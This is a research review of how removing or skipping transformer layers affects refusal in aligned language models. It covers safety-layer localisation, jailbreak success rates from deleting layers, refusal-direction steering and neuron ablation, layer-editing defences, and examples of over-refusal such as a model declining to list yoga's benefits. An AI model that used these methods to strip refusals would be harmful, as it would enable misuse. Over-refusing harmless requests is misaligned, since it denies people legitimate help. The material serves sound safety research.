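# How removing or skipping layers affects the safety behaviour of aligned language models

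## How layers are removed and how the loss is measured

Large language models are expensive to run, in large part because of their depth. Nearly all of them are transformers, which pass text through a stack of similar layers, and each layer takes up memory and adds computing time for every word the model produces. In 2024, several research groups reported that they could remove a quarter of the layers from a trained model, and in some cases half, with little change in its score on common tests of knowledge. This saving is attractive to anyone who wants to run a model on a phone or a single graphics card.

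Removing layers could also weaken a chat model's refusals. After training a model to predict text, developers train it further to follow instructions and refuse requests for help with things like fraud or weapons. A model with this extra training is often called aligned. The best-known studies of layer removal tested knowledge, reasoning and text prediction, but not refusal. If refusal disappeared sooner than ability, a shortened model could score well on those tests and still help with requests that the original would have refused. Whether this happens depends on the model, on how it is shortened, and to a surprising degree on which tests the experimenters choose.

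### The residual stream

One unit of the stack is a layer, or block. It has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier in the text, and a feed-forward part (an MLP, or multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. For every token, meaning a word or a piece of one, the model keeps a running vector of several thousand numbers. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. A layer does not replace the vector. It computes an update and adds it. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write the steps for layer $l$ like this:

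$$a_l = \mathrm{Attention}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(h_l)), \qquad \hat{h}_l = h_l + a_l$$

$$m_l = \mathrm{MLP}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(\hat{h}_l)), \qquad h_{l+1} = \hat{h}_l + m_l$$

Here $h_l$ is the running vector as it enters the layer, and Norm rescales a vector to a standard length. After the last layer, an output head turns the vector into probabilities for the next token. This design is called pre-norm because the rescaling happens before each part, and most current language models use it.

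Nothing rescales the running vector itself, so it tends to grow. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) derives this growth by assuming that each layer adds an independent random update of length 1. The expected squared lengths add up, so after $L$ layers the vector has a length of about $\sqrt{L}$. After 64 layers its length is about 8, so the 65th update is only an eighth as long as the vector. The cosine between the vector before and after that update is about 0.992, where 1 would mean no change in direction. Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, also conclude that in a freshly initialised pre-norm network, the deeper the layer, the more its output resembles its input.

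Training could in principle undo this by teaching later layers to produce larger updates. But larger updates need larger weights, and most developers train with weight decay, which penalises large weights. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) also points out that the rescaling at a layer's entrance removes information about the running vector's length, so the layer can fit the size of its update to the average token but not to individual tokens.

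Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, shows this pattern. Csordás and colleagues found that the size of each layer's update relative to the running vector holds steady through the first half of the network, drops sharply near the middle, and rises again only in the last few layers. Despite the smaller updates, skipping a single late layer harmed the prediction for the current token about as much as skipping an early one, though it hardly changed the computations in the layers above or the predictions for later tokens. They conclude that the second half of the network mostly refines the probabilities of the next word. This could matter for refusal, because a reply that begins with an apology and one that begins with "Sure" diverge at a single token.

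### Ways of cutting depth

Depth pruning permanently deletes whole layers from a trained model. The next remaining layer then receives the vector that would have entered the first deleted layer. Pruning makes the model smaller and faster. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) deleted about a quarter of the layers and measured a speed-up of around 1.3 times and a fall of roughly 20 to 25% in memory use.

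Layer skipping keeps all the weights but leaves out some layers at run time, so the choice can differ from one token to the next. Figliolia and Millidge trained models to do this. Before computing a layer, the model estimates from the geometry of the running vector how much the layer could contribute, and skips it if the estimate is too low. Models that skipped about 20 to 25% of their layers matched a full-depth model trained with the same total computing power. These models could adapt to skipping during training, unlike an ordinary model whose layers are skipped only afterwards.

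Early exit is a form of layer skipping that takes the output from an intermediate layer and skips the layers above it. It is feasible because the answer often forms before the final layer. Csordás and colleagues applied the output head to the running vector at every layer and found that the overlap with the model's final top five candidates starts to rise steeply around the middle layers.

Healing is a short fine-tuning run after pruning, meant to restore abilities the model lost. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, healed their models on 164 or 328 million tokens of ordinary web text, a tiny fraction of the original training data. Web text presumably contains few examples of an assistant declining a request, so healing on it could restore fluency without restoring much refusal. Men and colleagues tried replacing the removed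 layers with small feed-forward modules and retraining.

### Choosing the layers

Trying out every combination of layers would take far too long, so most methods rely on a cheap score. Men and colleagues use Block Influence, which is one minus the cosine similarity between a layer's input and its output, averaged over many tokens:

$$\mathrm{BI}_l = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{h_l \cdot h_{l+1}}{\lVert h_l\rVert\,\lVert h_{l+1}\rVert}\right]$$

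They run the model on a sample of text, rank the layers, and delete those with the lowest scores. Gromov and colleagues look for a run of $n$ neighbouring layers, and compare the vector entering the run with the vector leaving it. Their measure is the angular distance,

$$d(h_l, h_{l+n}) = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{h_l \cdot h_{l+n}}{\lVert h_l\rVert\,\lVert h_{l+n}\rVert}\right)$$

which is 0 for two vectors that point the same way and 0.5 for two at right angles. They compute it on the last token of each text sample, because only that token's vector depends on the whole sample, and then delete the run with the smallest distance. Real models offer plenty of candidates. *FoldGPT* (2024) reports cosine similarities above 0.9 for most intermediate layers, and above 0.8 across several consecutive layers in Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B.

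Both scores measure how far a layer turns the vector, but not how that turn affects the model's behaviour, which could be a problem for refusal. In an invented example, a vector of length 100 enters a layer, and the layer adds an update of length 5 at right angles to it. The output has a length of about 100.12, so the cosine between input and output is 100/100.12, or 0.9988. Block Influence is then 0.0012 and the angular distance 0.016, and either score would mark the layer as redundant. But if the model refuses only when the vector extends far enough along the direction of that update, removing the layer reduces the component that refusal depends on from 5 to 0, even though the vector as a whole barely changes.

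Refusal may well work somewhat like this. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the internal states for each group, and subtracted one average from the other to get a vector called the refusal direction. They computed it at every layer and at several token positions, and kept the candidate with the strongest effect on behaviour. Refusal rose and fell with the model's component along this direction. When they added the vector, models refused harmless requests too. Gemma 7B, for example, would not list the benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. The experiments do not establish that one layer produces the direction. If several layers each supply part of it, deleting one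 would weaken refusal rather than abolish it.

The failure in the invented example does occur, at least for ability. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any data set one can construct a transformer that answers every item correctly, but gets every item wrong once the layer with the lowest cosine-based score is removed. That score can be as close to zero as one likes, because later layers in the construction amplify a tiny change. The proof shows only that such a case is possible, but the paper also reports a real one. In the open model OLMo, layer 16 looks nearly irrelevant by cosine similarity, yet removing it cut accuracy by 66% on average over ten data sets. Across the middle layers of three models, the correlation between the cosine measure and the damage from removing a layer ranged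 from moderate (0.46 in absolute value, for Pythia) to very weak (0.15, for OLMo).

Their remedy is to remove each layer in turn and measure the drop in accuracy. Pruning a quarter of Llama-3-8B this way took 4.6 hours on average on one graphics card, compared with less than nine minutes using cosine similarity. The difference in speed largely explains why cosine similarity remains popular.

A layer's score also depends on the text used to compute it. Men and colleagues computed Block Influence on PG19, a collection of books, and Gromov and colleagues measured their distances on web text. A layer that makes large updates only on harmful requests would get a low score on either collection, even if it was important to refusal.

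### What ability tests register

Gromov and colleagues' main result is that accuracy on MMLU, a set of four-option multiple-choice exam questions, stayed almost flat as they removed more layers and then fell abruptly to the level of guessing. The fall came when they had removed 45 to 55% of the layers in the Llama-2 family, about 35% in Mistral-7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in the Qwen models. Accuracy on BoolQ, a yes-or-no reading test, followed much the same pattern.

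The same models did worse on other measures. After healing, the error in predicting ordinary web text rose slowly and steadily with every layer removed. In Llama-2-70B, scores on GSM8K (grade-school maths problems) and HellaSwag (multiple-choice common sense) began to fall with any pruning. Gromov and colleagues suggest that shallow layers hold much of the knowledge while deep layers matter for reasoning. To test whether the difficulty was instead in producing long answers, they had the pruned model write out its reasoning on MMLU before answering. Accuracy again held up well, which counts against that explanation, although the intact model scored only about 43% in this format, compared with 69% when it answered directly.

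The measured loss also depends on how answers are scored. Most multiple-choice scores come from comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the given options, without requiring it to write anything. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) applied three scoring methods to the same MMLU questions, with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Pruning looked mostly harmless when the score came from probabilities, but the middle and deep layers were necessary when the models had to generate their answers.

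The 2026 experiments of Shrestha and colleagues give the clearest numbers on this gap. They removed about a quarter of the layers from several instruction-tuned models, then healed them on answers that the intact model had written. The usual summary of such results is retention, the score after pruning divided by the score before. For a Llama-3.1-8B model pruned by Block Influence, average retention was 91% on seven multiple-choice tests but 62% on four tests of maths, code and summarising. Even healing on GSM8K's own training problems, with all weights free to change, did not close the gap:

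| Model | GSM8K, intact | GSM8K, pruned and healed (best score) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.3% | 51.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.4% | 65.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 46.1% | 11.3% |

To test whether the whole loss came from small errors accumulating over long answers, Shrestha and colleagues asked for single-digit answers to sums such as (7 + 5) − 6. Qwen's accuracy fell from 96% to 37% after pruning, and healing brought it back only to 74%, so the model had lost some of its ability to do arithmetic even when the answer was short. Healing with ten times the data raised average retention on the generative tests only from 0.468 to 0.480. The experiments used modest amounts of data and computing power, so they leave open whether a developer with far more of both could recover the rest.

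Simply removing the final quarter of the layers also did well on multiple-choice tests. Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reassessing Layer Pruning in LLMs*, compared seven selection methods and found this one hard to beat. Llama-3.1-8B's average over eight tests fell from 0.63 to 0.53 with this method, to 0.41 with Block Influence and to 0.31 with randomly chosen layers. In the version published in 2026, Lu and colleagues combine this cut with fine-tuning of the output head and the last three remaining layers, and report a lead of 5.62% to 17.27% over earlier methods on the same model. Shrestha and colleagues then ran both kinds of pruning through their generative tests, where Block Influence did better. After healing on the same set of prompts, the Llama model pruned by Block Influence kept 91% of its multiple-choice performance and 62% of its generative performance, compared with 84%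 and 30% for the model without its final layers.

Some of the damage to reasoning comes from removing the wrong layers. When Hinostroza and colleagues repeated the comparison on Llama-3-8B and chose layers by measured accuracy, removing two layers barely reduced GSM8K accuracy, and HellaSwag accuracy stayed above 75% with 22% of the layers gone. They also found that fine-tuning after pruning, known as healing, made even a random selection of layers competitive at 25% pruning, but at 50% the differences between methods were large again.

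Whether safety decays faster than capability therefore depends on how capability is measured. When Men and colleagues removed 27% of the layers from Llama-2-7B, its MMLU score fell from 45.4 to 44.0, but its score on XSum, a test of one-sentence news summaries, fell from 19.4 to 0.7. If the model's refusal behaviour had fallen by half, it would have decayed much faster than ability as measured by MMLU and much more slowly than ability as measured by XSum. Neither test is wrong, but a comparison with MMLU alone would make almost any loss of refusal look selective. A comparison with harder tasks sets a stricter standard for calling the loss selective, since maths and function calling are the first abilities to collapse in small instruction-tuned models.

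### How refusal is measured

The simplest safety measure is the refusal rate on harmful prompts, but a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. Experimenters therefore also need the refusal rate on harmless prompts, which measures over-refusal. The refusal gap is the rate on harmful prompts minus the rate on harmless ones. A large gap means that the model still distinguishes between the two kinds of request.

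Harmful compliance is the share of harmful prompts that receive real, usable help. It is closer to what people worry about, but harder to measure, because a person or an automated judge has to assess the content of each reply. Attack success rate, a related measure from research on jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's refusals), is the share of harmful prompts on which a judge decides that an attacked or altered model complied. For a pruned model, the pruning takes the place of the attack.

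An attack success rate means little without the rate for the intact model under the same conditions. Arditi and colleagues report that unmodified Llama-2 7B complied with none of the plain harmful requests and unmodified Qwen 14B with 9.5% of them. The system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, can change the rate even more. One altered version of Llama-2 7B had an attack success rate of 22.6% with its default system prompt and 79.9% without it.

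Pruned models may produce broken text, which makes their safety harder to measure than in most jailbreak research. Many experiments detect refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". If a damaged model answers a harmful request by repeating one word forty times, the phrase search counts the reply as a non-refusal, which is easy to report as compliance. A classifier that looks for dangerous content counts the same reply as safe. If the model instead repeats an apology, the phrase search records a refusal. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that phrase matching does not check whether a reply is coherent or harmful, so they add a second score from Llama Guard 2, a model trained to detect harmful content. The second score helps, but nonsense can still be counted as a safe non-refusal.

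Four invented models show how the measures work together:

| Invented model | Refuses harmful prompts | Refuses harmless prompts | Refusal gap | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 95% | 5% | 90 points | 4% |
| Refuses nearly everything | 98% | 96% | 2 points | 1% |
| Answers nearly everything | 6% | 3% | 3 points | 88% |
| Produces broken text | 4% | 4% | 0 points | 2% |

A model that answers everything and a model that produces nonsense have almost the same refusal rate. The nonsense model also looks safer than the intact one if harmful compliance is the only measure. To distinguish these cases, an experiment needs to measure both refusal and harmful compliance, and check whether the model can still write coherently.

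Shrestha and colleagues checked for broken text by counting repeated four-token sequences and measuring how similar a model's replies to different prompts had become. Fluency was not a reliable sign of whether a model had kept its other abilities. Without layer 24, Mistral rambled after giving a valid answer, but its test scores hardly changed. In Qwen and Llama, removing certain layers caused steep drops in maths and coding while the prose stayed largely intact.

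### Correcting for chance

Retention has a flaw when guessing earns points. Take an invented model with a balanced refusal score, meaning the average of two rates: how often it refuses harmful prompts, and how often it answers harmless ones. A model that ignores the content of the request gets 0.5 on this score, whether it refuses everything, refuses nothing or flips a coin. Suppose that pruning lowers the score from 0.85 to 0.65. Raw retention is 0.65/0.85, or 0.76, which sounds like a moderate loss. Chance-corrected retention subtracts the guessing score $c$ from both figures first:

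$$\frac{s_{\text{after}} - c}{s_{\text{before}} - c} = \frac{0.65 - 0.5}{0.85 - 0.5} \approx 0.43$$

The model has lost more than half of its ability to tell harmful from harmless requests. The refusal gap gives the same result without any correction. A balanced score of 0.85 corresponds to a gap of 70 points and a score of 0.65 to a gap of 30 points, and 30/70 is again 0.43.

Ability scores also need to be corrected for guessing. Hinostroza and colleagues make this correction when they measure a layer's relevance, which they define as one minus the corrected retention after removing that layer, but much of the pruning literature reports raw figures. In the experiments of Lu and colleagues, pruning Llama-3.1-8B by Block Influence reduced its MMLU score from 67.9% to 24.2%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, yet its raw retention is 36%. Deleting the layers with the smallest weights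 did more damage and left the model near guessing level on most of the tests. Shrestha and colleagues list this second model with an average retention of 47% across seven multiple-choice tests. The model had lost almost all of its ability, but if its refusal gap were zero, the 47% would wrongly suggest that it had lost safety first and kept nearly half of its ability.

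## Deleting layers to find the ones refusal depends on

Removing layers and checking whether the model still refuses can show which layers refusal depends on. In *Causality Analysis for Evaluating the Security of Large Language Models*, Zhao, Li and Sun (2023) first skipped one layer at a time, passing its input directly to the next layer, and measured how much the model's output changed. They tested Llama-2-13B on 25 harmless, 25 harmful and 25 jailbreak prompts. On the harmful prompts, one early layer (layer 3, counting from 0) had far more influence than any other. Influence was spread more evenly across layers on the harmless and jailbreak prompts.

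But skipping that layer did not make the model comply. In the published example, it still refused to write a script for attacking software, though the probability of the refusal's first word fell from above 0.99 to 0.37. It also refused a harmless request to name the largest planet in the solar system. In Llama-2-7B, the most influential layer was layer 1, and without it the model answered both harmless and harmful prompts with a string of zeros. A layer can evidently strongly affect how a model answers harmful prompts without having much to do with refusal in particular.

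A year later the group removed several neighbouring layers at once, and this time the models complied. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Layer-specific Editing* that refusal depends on a few early layers, which they called safety layers. The paper is an early statement of this idea, which much later work has taken up or disputed.

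### The search

For each harmful prompt, Zhao and colleagues deleted a run of neighbouring layers, let the shortened model answer, and had GPT-4 judge the answer. A run could start at any layer except the first and contain anywhere from one layer to about half the model. A 32-layer model such as Llama-2-7B has about 400 such runs. Whenever deleting a run led to a harmful answer, every layer in that run gained a point. For example, if the model complied without layers 3 to 5, each of those three layers gained a point. The researchers treated the layers with the most points across all prompts as the safety layers.

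The researchers tested Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B on 100 prompts without jailbreak wording, drawn at random from AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. Removing layers raised attack success rates in all four models, though the paper shows the rates only as bars without printed values, on a scale that ends at 60%. The analysis identified mainly early layers and almost no later ones. To choose layers for a defence, the researchers also ran the analysis on 200 prompts from a 2023 competition. They chose layers 4 to 6 in Llama-2-7B and layers 2 to 6 in Mistral-7B, all within the first quarter of the network.

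Mistral and Vicuna often answer harmful requests even with no layers removed, so Zhao and colleagues gave them a system prompt asking for safe replies. Mistral-7B complied with 64.8% of plain harmful requests without any system prompt and 3.3% with this one. Deleting layers from these two models may therefore have weakened their response to the system prompt's instruction as much as any trained tendency to refuse.

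According to the paper's main text, the search stops at the first run of layers whose removal leads to a harmful response, but the pseudocode in the appendix has no such stop. The pseudocode starts with runs beginning at layer 1 and works upward, so a search that stopped at its first success would favour early layers because it reached them first. The printed examples suggest that the search continued after its first success. They list two successes for Llama-2-7B on the same request, about siphoning petrol, one without layers 3 to 5 and one without layers 7 to 11.

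If the search did try every run of consecutive layers, the middle layers were in more runs than the early or late ones. In a 32-layer model, layer 16 belongs to about 150 of the 400 runs, layer 4 to about 60, and layer 1 to only 17. If all runs were equally likely to break refusal, the middle layers would therefore collect the most points. A peak among the early layers would then be evidence that removing them weakens refusal more than removing other layers does.

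### Hundreds of chances to fail

The success rates are harder to interpret than the layer counts because the search tries hundreds of shortened models on every prompt, while a developer who prunes a model ends up with only one. The description of the search suggests that a prompt counts as a success if any of the shortened models gives a harmful answer. Zhao, Li and Sun (2025) state this criterion explicitly in *SoK*. They repeated the deletions on 500 AdvBench prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge, and report that attack success rose from 0% to 92.8% for Llama-2-7B, 91.4% for Qwen2.5-7B and 92.6% for Llama-3.1-8B.

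Such a rate can be high even if every shortened model is almost as safe as the original. Suppose that each of 400 shortened models refuses 99.5% of harmful prompts, and that their failures are independent. The chance that at least one of them fails on a given prompt is

$$1 - 0.995^{400} \approx 0.87$$

Real failures are correlated because neighbouring runs share most of their layers, so the true inflation is probably smaller. Still, 92.8% is a best case for an attacker who can pick a different deletion for each prompt, and it is a poor guide to how often any one pruned Llama-2-7B would comply. To measure that rate, an experimenter would have to use one set of prompts to choose which run of layers to delete, then test the pruned model on another set.

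The bars in the 2024 chart might come from deleting one fixed set of layers from each model, since Zhao and colleagues describe them as rates before and after pruning the safety layers. But they do not specify which layers that set would include, and the procedure they describe searches for layers separately for each prompt.

Errors by the judge add to the problem, since with 400 attempts per prompt even a rare false alarm will turn up often. Some of the successes in the appendix look doubtful. Without layers 7 to 11, Llama-2-7B answered the request about siphoning petrol by suggesting a trip to a petrol station to fill a tank. The answer listed for Llama-2-13B on how to hide a corpse is the first step of a money-laundering guide. It matches the entry above it word for word, so it may be a copying error. Most of the printed answers show that the model did not refuse, but they break off after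 a sentence or two, so it's hard to tell whether it went on to give usable help.

### Refusal or general damage

Zhao and colleagues did not measure what else the shortened models lost. Citing Men and colleagues, they limited each run of deleted layers to half the network to keep the output meaningful. But Men and colleagues removed the layers with the lowest Block Influence, so their results are weak evidence that output stays meaningful when the run starts at layer 1.

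Removing layers sometimes visibly damaged the model's answers. Vicuna-7B without layers 3 to 7 answered an unrelated request by repeating that one should explain "the concept of the bomb". Llama-2-13B without layers 4 to 8 answered a request for help with money laundering by advising the user to sort the dirty money from grandma's attic. GPT-4 judged both answers not harmful, but when layer 9 was also removed from Llama-2-13B, it judged the money-laundering answer harmful. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some early layers are also crucial for understanding the prompt, so a shortened model may neither refuse nor give a harmful answer.

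Other cases suggest a more selective loss, in which the model stops refusing but can still respond on topic. Without layers 3 to 5, Llama-2-7B began its reply to a request about selling organs with "Sure" and stayed on the subject, in slightly broken English.

The search also deleted runs of late layers, and these deletions rarely led to harmful answers, so removing an arbitrary part of the network is not enough. However, the comparison is not quite fair, because deleting early layers may simply do more damage overall. Csordás and colleagues found that late layers hardly affect the predictions for later tokens. A better test would compare early and late deletions that reduce the model's ability by the same amount. It would also include harmless prompts, which the search left out and which are needed to calculate the refusal gap. The current evidence fits two explanations: the early layers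 may contribute something specific to refusal, or they may help the model understand requests in general, and refusal may fail when that understanding becomes too poor.

### A defence that edits the early layers

Zhao and colleagues used their finding to build a defence against jailbreaks, called Layer-specific Editing. Its aim is to train early and middle layers so that the last few layers all favour a refusal. To find which late layers need correcting, they feed the model successful jailbreak prompts and apply its output head to the running vector at each layer. This gives every layer $l$ a set of token scores $v_l$, from which they calculate a toxic score:

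$$T(h_l) = \frac{v_l(t_{\text{toxic}})}{\max(v_l)}$$

Here $t_{\text{toxic}}$ is a token from the harmful answer that the full model gives, such as "Sure". If a layer gives "Sorry" a score of 0.6 and "Sure" 0.4, its toxic score is 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. Layers that average above 0.5 become targets, and in both Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B these were layers 29, 30 and 31. The training then adjusts the chosen early and middle layers to reduce

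$$L_{\text{edit}} = -\log P_f(Y_{\text{safe}} \mid X_{\text{harm}}, h_t)$$

for each target layer $t$, where $X_{\text{harm}}$ is a harmful prompt and $Y_{\text{safe}}$ a suitable refusal. The weights of the target layers themselves stay as they were.

In Mistral-7B, the edit reduced the success rates of five jailbreak methods from 85–100% to 8–13%, and compliance with plain harmful requests from 64.8% to zero. In Llama-2-7B, which was much safer to begin with, no attack succeeded on more than 0.9% of prompts. Helpfulness barely changed. On MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation scored out of 10, Mistral fell from 7.26 to 7.08 and Llama from 6.55 to 6.48.

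They also edited different sets of layers in Mistral-7B. The attack figures here are averages over four of the jailbreak methods.

| Edited layers | Average attack success | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 7.26 |
| 4 | 21% | 6.94 |
| 13 | 25% | 7.13 |
| 26 | 87% | 7.04 |
| 2 to 9 | 9% | 6.64 |
| 2 to 6 and 13 to 15 | 11% | 7.08 |
| 2 to 6 and 26 to 28 | 24% | 6.78 |

Zhao and colleagues see this as confirmation that early layers are crucial, and editing layer 26 alone did achieve little. But editing layer 13 worked almost as well as editing layer 4 and reduced helpfulness less, even though they had chosen layer 13 because it contributed little to refusal in the deletion search. Editing only early layers gave the strongest protection and the lowest MT-Bench score. They attribute the low score to the model becoming oversensitive to harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The table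 suggests that an edit needs to come early enough for later layers to act on it, which is a weaker claim than that refusal is located in layers 2 to 6.

An outside test found a much higher cost. Wang, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *DELMAN*, rebuilt the defence from its published description, because they found no official code, and trained it on 200 prompts from another collection, HarmBench. It still blocked most attacks:

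| Model | Average attack success, before and after | MT-Bench, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 82.1%, 8.8% | 6.77, 3.70 |
| Llama-2-7B | 23.2%, 2.6% | 6.89, 5.80 |

Protection also varied across other prompt collections. GCG, an attack that appends a computed string of characters to the request, succeeded against the edited Vicuna-7B 3% of the time on HarmBench but 34% of the time on JailbreakBench. Wang and colleagues tested the defence as a rival to their own, and their version may differ from the original in important ways, so the size of the loss is uncertain. Even so, the "negligible" loss in the original paper seems to depend a good deal on the details of the training.

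Their own method edits layers 7 and 8. They took these layers from earlier work on changing facts stored in a model and did not search for safety layers. The edit reduced average attack success to 6.7% in Vicuna-7B and 0.1% in Llama-2-7B. If layers chosen for an unrelated purpose work this well, the success of an edit is weak evidence about where refusal normally comes from. This also applies to later defences that target particular layers, such as Layer-AdvPatcher by Ouyang, Gu and colleagues (2025), which patches them using unlearning (training a model to stop producing certain outputs).

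### Later evidence on the early layers

The 2025 repetition also points to early layers, although it comes from the same group. In Llama-2-7B, layer 2 appeared in harmful runs for about 76% of prompts. The share dropped sharply over the next few layers and was close to zero beyond layer 13. However, the peak moved from layers 4 to 6 in the 2024 paper to layer 2, which is close to the layer whose removal made the same model print zeros. This makes general damage to the model a greater concern.

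In *SoK*, Zhao and colleagues also intervened on Llama-2-7B without deleting anything. They switched off individual neurons that helped predict whether a prompt was harmful and, in a separate experiment, pushed the running vector towards its average for harmless prompts. Each attack success rate in these experiments comes from one fixed intervention, which avoids the problem of hundreds of attempts per prompt.

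| Layers changed | Neurons switched off | Running vector pushed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 8 | 10.8% | 66.8% |
| 12 to 18 | 8.0% | 58.4% |
| 22 to 28 | 0.4% | 54.8% |
| All | 46.8% | 92.8% |

The early layers had the largest effect in both experiments, but only by a small margin. With 500 prompts, the difference between 10.8% and 8.0% is 14 prompts. Switching off neurons throughout the network had a far larger effect than switching them off in any one group of layers, so refusal appears to depend on many layers. Pushing the running vector defeated refusal on more than half of the prompts even when done late in the network.

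The appendix to the 2024 paper contains another reason for doubt. Zhao and colleagues took 50 jailbreak prompts and changed as few words as possible to make a plainly harmful and a harmless version of each. The running vectors for the three versions stayed very similar through layers 0 to 10, and the harmless prompts separated clearly from the other two only from about layer 11. Early layers could still make a small change that later ones amplify, but the separation appears closer to the middle of the network, where other researchers, using a different test, have placed the safety layers.

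## Evidence that refusal is concentrated in the middle layers

Deleting layers is an imprecise way to locate refusal, because a model may stop refusing only because it no longer understands the request. Two other groups kept every layer in place. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, compared the internal states that harmful and harmless prompts produce, then amplified the layers where the two begin to differ. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, copied weights from safety-trained models into models without that training. Both groups place refusal somewhat deeper than the early layers that Zhao and colleagues identified by deletion.

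### Where harmful and harmless prompts separate

Li and colleagues studied four chat models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They computed the cosine similarity at each layer between the hidden states for pairs of prompts (two harmless, two harmful, or one of each). They used the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, where the model starts its reply.

The harmless pairs provide a baseline. A request for a recipe and a question about tax differ in topic, so their vectors differ too. If a harmless and a harmful prompt differ by more than that, the model's state reflects something besides an ordinary change of topic. The extra difference can be written as an angle:

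$$\Delta_l = \theta_l^{\text{NM}} - \theta_l^{\text{NN}}$$

Here $\theta_l^{\text{NM}}$ is the average angle at layer $l$ between the vectors for a normal and a malicious prompt, and $\theta_l^{\text{NN}}$ is the average angle for two normal prompts. For example, if two normal prompts have a cosine similarity of 0.8 (an angle of 37 degrees) and a normal and a malicious prompt have a similarity of 0.6 (53 degrees), the gap is 16 degrees. Li and colleagues found a clear gap in the middle layers of all four models.

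The pattern also appears in other models. In *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) repeated the analysis on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, drawing 500 pairs of each kind. The gap was almost zero in the earliest layers, widened steeply from the middle layers on, and then levelled off. They describe the shape of the curves without giving exact layers, so their result supports the general pattern but not any particular range.

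The levelling-off is relevant to pruning because it suggests that the later layers mostly carry the separation forward. A separation that forms in the running vector at layer 10 can still be there at layer 30 even if no later layer contributes to it.

Some of the gap could come from the choice of prompts. Zhang and colleagues took their harmless prompts from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, and their harmful ones from jailbreak attacks. The two sets probably differ in length and style as well as intent. Li and colleagues partly addressed this problem by running the comparison on the pre-trained versions of three of their models, from before any chat training (Microsoft released no such version of Phi-3). They concluded that the safety layers result from alignment, since any difference in style between the prompts would be there whichever model was tested. But chat models have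 also had ordinary instruction training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of safety training.

The gap may also reflect how dangerous a request sounds rather than whether it is harmful. Zhang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the model's internal states to tell 100 malicious prompts from 100 harmless ones, which worked well in many layers. But the classifiers labelled most harmless prompts that merely sound dangerous as malicious. The result was the same with 1,000 prompts of each kind. Even if the middle layers respond to how dangerous a request sounds, that could still be what drives refusal in practice, since the unmodified Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 65% of the prompts in a difficult set of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

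### Amplifying candidate layers

The curves show only roughly where the separation happens. To set the boundaries, Li and colleagues multiplied the weights of a candidate range of layers by a factor $\alpha$ slightly above 1 and counted how many harmless questions the model then refused. The questions contained alarming words, as in "How to kill the process?", which is about stopping a computer program. Over-refusal is a convenient measure because an aligned model already refuses nearly all plainly harmful requests, so its refusal rate on those can't rise much.

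They then extended the range by one layer and counted over-refusals again. The count should rise if the added layer contributes to refusal and fall if it doesn't, because amplifying it then dilutes the share of the safety-related weights. The boundary is therefore where the count peaks. As a check in the other direction, they used a scaling factor below 1, which made the models less safe.

Baek, in a seminar presentation of *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, lists the final ranges, shown here with each model's total number of layers:

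| Model | Layers in total | Safety layers | Approximate position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 32 | 6 to 12 | 19–38% of depth |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 32 | 6 to 14 | 19–44% |
| Gemma-2B-it | 18 | 6 to 11 | 33–61% |
| Phi-3-mini | 32 | 11 to 15 | 34–47% |

The two Llama ranges lie mostly in the second quarter of the network, so "middle" is a loose description. In Llama-2-7B, the range shares only layer 6 with the layers that Zhao and colleagues chose for their defence (4 to 6). The two methods therefore disagree, but by less than the words "early" and "middle" suggest.

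This procedure has its own weaknesses. When the range grows, over-refusals may fall because the extra amplification damages the model's output, even if the new layer is relevant to refusal. Since the test questions are harmless but sound dangerous, the method could also favour layers that respond to alarming words over layers that process the user's intent. Baek also points out that Li and colleagues tested few models, used a private data set of only 721 items, and did not try strong and varied jailbreaks.

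### Freezing the middle layers

Fine-tuning a chat model on new data can weaken its refusals, sometimes even when the data are harmless. To reduce this damage, Li and colleagues froze the weights of the safety layers they had identified while the other layers learned the new task, a method they call Safely Partial-Parameter Fine-Tuning. They tried it with ordinary data, openly harmful data, and two kinds of data that attack the model less directly, one of which plants a hidden trigger. According to Baek's summary, the models gave far fewer harmful answers than after full fine-tuning and did about as well on the new task.

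This is good evidence that changes to the middle layers cause much of the damage that fine-tuning does to refusal. But fine-tuning usually changes the other layers only slightly, so they can keep doing whatever they did for refusal, whereas pruning removes them. A model could depend on layer 25 to express a refusal and still pass the freezing test, as long as fine-tuning left layer 25 roughly as it was.

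### Copying weights from a safety-trained model

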